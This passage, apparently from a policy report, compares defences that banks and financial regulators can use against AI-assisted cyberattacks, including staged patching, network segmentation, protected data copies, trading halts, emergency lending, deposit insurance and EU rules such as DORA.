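Most banks need only the first level to look for flaws in their own systems. But the operator of a European payment system would need the third to test it with the fewest restrictions, and Anthropic reviews applications for that level together with the US government. European defenders therefore still depend on the US government for some of the most important tests, although they could use an open model instead.

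OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue for common defensive work and Red for more sensitive work. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September and promised $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support over about six months. The intended recipients include community and regional banks. The support consists of credits and services, not cash (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*), so a small bank would still have to pay the staff who install the repairs.

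Banks can also benefit without using a model directly. In August, Anthropic began building Mythos 5 into security products that give customers a suggested patch or an alert but do not let them instruct the model (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). This restriction makes misuse harder, and the products suit small banks with few specialists. Neither company publishes a full list of users, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the world's banks have access.

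### Installing patches in stages

A bank can limit the damage from a bad patch by installing it on a few machines first, and on the rest only if those keep working. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers in 2024 because the company sent it to all its customers at once. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of those computers first and stopped when they crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000. The company has since promised to release such updates in stages.

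This caution slows patching. Suppose a bank patches 1% of its machines, waits six hours, extends the patch to 10% and waits another six hours before patching the rest. 90% of its machines are then exposed for at least 12 hours. Attackers with AI may need less time than that, and the ESRB warns of "unpatchable time windows", in which attackers can exploit a flaw before a bank can test and install the patch.

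A bank with an unpatched flaw can patch its internet-facing machines before its account system. It can also filter out the kind of message that triggers the flaw, or suspend the service. A filter takes much less time to install than a patch, but an attacker may find a message that gets past it. Suspending the service is safer but causes an outage.

Testing in stages also misses some faults. A patch may work on 10% of a bank's machines but fail when all of them run it, or fail only at the end of the month, when the bank calculates interest. Still, if hurried patches did cause the American bank outages of November 2026, staging would probably have made them smaller.

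### Dividing the network into compartments

Network segmentation means dividing a bank's computers into groups and tightly controlling the connections between them. An intruder who takes over a laptop in the marketing department should be unable to reach the machines that send payments. Adrian and colleagues' top recommendation is to limit the "blast radius" of a breach, meaning how much damage it can do. Segmentation works even against flaws nobody has found yet.

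Some of the best evidence for isolating the computers that a bank connects to Swift comes from the 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank. Police investigating the theft said that the bank had no firewall and that its cheap second-hand network equipment did not separate those computers from the rest. Swift now requires its members to isolate them. Because Swift introduced other security rules at the same time, nobody can say how many thefts this one has prevented.

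South Korea made its banks separate their internal networks from the internet after the 2013 attacks. In 2026 intruders got customers' data from minor systems, but nobody has reported that they changed the main account records. The separation may have protected those records, or the intruders may have wanted only data.

The same barriers keep out AI services that could help the defenders. Lee reports that since June, South Korean regulators have been discussing looser separation rules so that banks can use outside AI to look for flaws. But the connection to that AI could also let an intruder in. A bank could avoid this by running an open model inside its own network, if it will accept a somewhat weaker model and pay for the computers.

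Segmentation fails when an intruder uses a route that the bank has to leave open. Adrian and colleagues note that the vast majority of detected attacks involve no malicious software and move through authorised pathways, for instance with a stolen password. The exceptions that banks make for suppliers and for employees who work in several departments give intruders more routes.

Compartments can be worth having even if they only delay an intruder. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over the simulated company Zero Energy. A delay that long is valuable to a bank whose staff investigate alarms within an hour, but almost worthless if they take two days.

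### Restoring accounts from a protected copy

If an attack destroys a bank's records, the bank needs a copy that the attackers could not reach. American financial firms set up Sheltered Harbor in 2015 for this purpose. Every night, a participating bank converts its customers' account data into a standard format, encrypts it and stores it in a vault separate from its own network, where nobody can alter it. If the bank can't restore its own systems, another firm can load the copy and give customers access to their money.

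The standard format lets one bank quickly read another's files, which it otherwise couldn't do because banks' systems are so different. The vault is also fairly cheap compared with running a complete second bank, but it holds only what customers need for basic banking. Banks have tested the process, but none has publicly reported relying on it after a real attack.

Even a clean copy does not show which of the latest transactions are genuine. Suppose a customer has $10,000 at midnight, when her bank makes its copy. The next day,

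- her employer, which uses another bank, pays her $3,000;
- she pays $8,000 to a car dealer, who also uses another bank;
- she sends $1,000 to her sister, who uses the same bank;
- an intruder with her password sends $4,000 to an account elsewhere.

The bank's computers then fail. Her last balance was zero and the vault has $10,000, but her correct balance is $4,000 if the bank has to refund the theft.

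The bank can find its payments to and from other banks in the payment network's records. Those records also include the theft, which looks like any other payment because the intruder used the right password. The network has no record of a customer's transfer to her sister at the same bank. To confirm that transfer, the bank has to rely on its own logs, which the intruder may have altered, or ask the two sisters.

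The bank also cannot reverse the payments it disputes. Large-payment systems such as Fedwire treat a completed payment as final, so that the recipient can safely spend the money. This rule prevents an attack on one bank from casting doubt on money that has already passed through several others, but it means the attacked bank has to persuade the recipient to return the money, go to court or take the loss.

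The problem grows with the time the intruder spent inside. If the last clean copy is three weeks old, a bank that handles a million transactions a day has to check and re-enter 15 working days of transactions, or 15 million in total. Banks can shorten this work by regularly comparing their records with other banks' and by keeping logs on separate systems, where an administrator of the main system cannot change them.

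### Rebuilding the machines and finding other ways to pay

A bank also needs clean computers to load the records onto. If intruders may have hidden code in the machines, staff have to wipe them and reinstall everything from trusted copies, which engineers call bare-metal recovery. Staff usually restore the login system first, because nearly everything else depends on it.

The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild its computer systems after the NotPetya attack in 2017. Its chairman said that staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. *Wired* reported that they recovered the login directory only because a power cut in Ghana had taken one copy offline before the malware could reach it. Ten days was fast for a company of that size, but market infrastructure is supposed to resume work within two hours.

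In the meantime, a bank can send its most urgent payments by another route, as the American supplier's customers did through Fedwire's website and phone line. A central bank has to prepare a substitute for its own system, preferably with different software so that the same flaw does not disable both. From 2014, the Bank of England could use a backup settlement system run by Swift. But when its main system failed for about nine hours that October, the Bank repaired it instead of switching to the backup.

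That may have been the right decision, since switching systems in the middle of the day can lose payments and the backup did less than the main system. But the decision shows that a spare system is of little use unless staff have practised switching to it and back. Most substitutes also carry fewer payments or require more cash, so someone has to decide in advance which payments go first.

### Halting trading

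Circuit breakers on American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m. Separate rules pause trading in a single share if its price moves too far too fast.

Some economists argue that halts make crashes worse. A trader who fears being unable to sell after a 7% fall may sell after a 6% fall, which pushes the price towards the limit and makes others hurry too. They call this the magnet effect.

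China's experience in January 2016 fits the argument. A new rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%. On 7 January, shares fell by 5% within the first 15 minutes of trading. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within a minute or two. The authorities dropped the rule after four trading days. But investors had other reasons to sell, including the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so the rule may have sped up a fall that would have happened anyway.

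The American trading halts of March 2020 are evidence to the contrary. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days that month, triggering a halt each time, but never reached the next limit of 13%. An industry working group that studied those days for the exchanges found no significant rush to sell as the 7% limit approached. This evidence is limited because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left hardly any time for a rush to develop.

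The gap between limits probably matters. After the first halt in China, shares had to fall only two more percentage points to close the market, so anyone who delayed selling could expect to be locked in. In the United States, the next limit was six points away and triggered only another short halt. The magnet effect is therefore a good reason to set limits far apart, but not to abolish them.

Halts in individual shares can also distort the prices of funds that own them. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders could not work out what a fund was worth while the shares it owned were not trading, so some funds fell much further than their holdings did.

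In a cyberattack, a trading halt is most useful against false news, which officials can disprove within minutes. It is much less useful if a clearing house really has lost its records, because 15 minutes is too short to restore them. A halt on one exchange also doesn't stop people from trading elsewhere, demanding more margin or withdrawing bank deposits.

### Cancelling trades made at absurd prices

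Exchanges can cancel trades that were obviously mistakes. After the crash of 2010, they decided to cancel trades at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash. This protects someone whose program sold a $100 share for a cent, but it can hurt the buyers who stop a crash. Suppose a trader buys that share at $40 and sells it at $90 when the price recovers. If the exchange then cancels every trade at $40 or below, he has sold a share he no longer owns and may have to buy another for $100, which would turn his $50 profit into a $10 loss.

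Buyers who expect exchanges to cancel trades made during a crash will stay away, which makes the crash deeper. Exchanges therefore now publish their limits for cancelling trades in advance and try to decide quickly. They also refuse to cancel trades solely because a firm's software was at fault. In August 2012, a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six shares, and Knight lost more than $440 million. After an attack on many brokers at once, regulators would face much more pressure to cancel trades and be much less certain which ones were genuine.

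### Emergency loans and deposit insurance

Central banks can create as much of their own currency as they need, so they can lend to a sound bank for as long as it has assets to pledge as collateral. The Fed's 1985 loan to the Bank of New York is the clearest example of such a loan covering a computer failure. It worked because the bank had government bonds to pledge and the fault lasted only about a day.

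Emergency borrowing from a central bank can fail even when the computers are working, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. The Fed's review of the collapse found that the bank had pledged too little collateral to the Fed, had run no tests in 2022 of its ability to borrow, and could not quickly move its securities from the other institutions that held them. After an attack on those institutions, even a better-prepared bank might be unable to move its securities quickly. Supervisors can reduce this risk cheaply by making banks pledge assets in advance and practise borrowing.

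A loan does not repair a bank's records, however. A bank might owe its customers $10 billion in total but have lost the record of how much it owes each one. The central bank can lend it $10 billion. If the customers then claim a total of $11 billion, the bank has enough cash to pay every valid claim but cannot tell which claims are valid. The central bank also has to decide whether the borrower is solvent and really owns the collateral, and both judgments depend on records that the attack has put in doubt.

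Deposit insurance gives customers less reason to run, because they get their money back even if the bank fails. It covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank in the United States, €100,000 in the EU and £120,000 in Britain. Iyer and Puri studied a 2001 run on an Indian bank and found that insured depositors were less likely to withdraw, but many still did. The companies most likely to start a modern run keep far more in their accounts than the insurance covers. At Silicon Valley Bank, about 94% of deposits were uninsured.

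Deposit insurance also pays out only when a bank fails, so it doesn't help a family that can't buy food because of an outage. To pay the right people, the insurer needs the failed bank's records, so an integrity attack could delay payment. Large American banks must be able to calculate each customer's insured balance within 24 hours of failing, but the calculation is reliable only if the underlying data are correct. Data vaults would therefore help insurers as much as banks.

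### What the law requires

The EU has the most comprehensive rules. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, exchanges and most other financial firms. They have to test their defences, and the most important firms also have to let testers imitate a real attack at least every three years. All firms covered by the act have to keep backups on separate systems and check restored data against other records. These data checks help with the customer's missing transactions only if those transactions were also recorded elsewhere.

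A firm must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it. Banks in the United States must notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that an incident is serious. These reports come too late to stop an intruder who moves between machines in half an hour, but they can help other firms look for the same intruder. Meeting short deadlines also takes time from staff who are trying to contain the attack.

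The ECB has used its existing powers to ask more of banks. In May 2026 it pressed them to repair flaws faster, when American regulators had set no formal expectations (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*). In July it gave them until 31 October to close gaps in their defences against AI-assisted attacks. The order also covered the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026).

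The ECB's latest annual review found weaknesses in cybersecurity and other technology at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). Most banks therefore still had significant work left after more than a year under DORA. The review does not show that the October deadline failed, because supervisors probably collected much of their evidence before it.

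The ESRB notes that some rules also slow urgent patches by making banks test and document every change. Supervisors could let banks use a shorter procedure for flaws that attackers can already exploit, and accept that some of those patches will cause outages.

### Overseeing the suppliers that banks share

An individual bank has little power over a large cloud company, so DORA lets EU authorities supervise the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The list did not include specialist AI developers such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

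The authorities can inspect a supplier and recommend changes. If it refuses to cooperate, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with revenue of $100 billion a year, the maximum fine is about $2.7 million a day, or roughly $500 million in all. As a last resort, regulators can tell banks to stop using a supplier, but this is hard to do when the supplier has no substitute.

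DORA requires firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, to show who depends on whom. The ESRB warns that these registers may miss the suppliers' own suppliers and the open-source code they all use, and that some firms are exempt. Hundreds of banks could therefore depend on the same small program without anyone noticing.

Britain has had similar rules since 1 January 2025, but they apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates, and in 2026 regulators were still waiting for the first designation. The rules therefore covered no suppliers in October 2025, when a failure at Amazon's cloud business disrupted several British banks. Since 1962, American regulators have been able to examine companies that provide certain services to banks, but this did not prevent the attack on the supplier of more than 50 lenders.

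Cross-border coordination is less binding. EU authorities began setting up a framework in 2024 to share information and coordinate their response to a major cyber incident. In 2025 the FSB published a common format for incident reports, so that a bank operating in several countries could report an attack the same way in each. Countries can choose whether to use it. Officials have practised together, but no real attack has yet tested whether they would share bad news quickly or protect their own banks first.

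Several other measures are still only proposals, including the promise between states not to falsify financial data. South Korea has not settled how far to relax network separation. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for rating how dangerous it is when someone gets around a model's safeguards, which might prevent another dispute like the one in June.

### The defences compared

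| Defence | Link of the chain | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws with AI | Attacker gets in | Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox version | Repairs are slower than discovery |
| Early access to models | Attacker gets in | Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws | The head start is short, and governments can interrupt it |
| Staged patching | Attacker gets in, payments fail | CrowdStrike's unstaged update crashed 8.5 million computers | Machines waiting for the patch stay exposed |
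| Segmentation | Damage reaches a shared system | Bangladesh Bank lacked it | Stolen passwords and authorised routes |
| Data vaults and rebuilding | Payments fail | Maersk rebuilt its computers in ten days | Recent transactions remain in doubt |
| Substitute payment routes | Payments fail | Workarounds after the attack on the American supplier | Low capacity, and most need the central bank's system |
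| Circuit breakers | People and programs react | American halts in March 2020 | Too short for real damage to records |
| Cancelling trades | People and programs react | Exchanges did it after the 2010 crash | May scare off buyers |
| Central bank lending | Backstops | The 1985 loan to the Bank of New York | Cannot show who owns what |
| Deposit insurance | People react, backstops | Insured depositors were less likely to join a run in India | Large deposits, and payouts that rely on the bank's records |
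| Laws and supplier oversight | All five | DORA is in force, and the ECB's review is finding weaknesses | Finding a weakness does not repair it |
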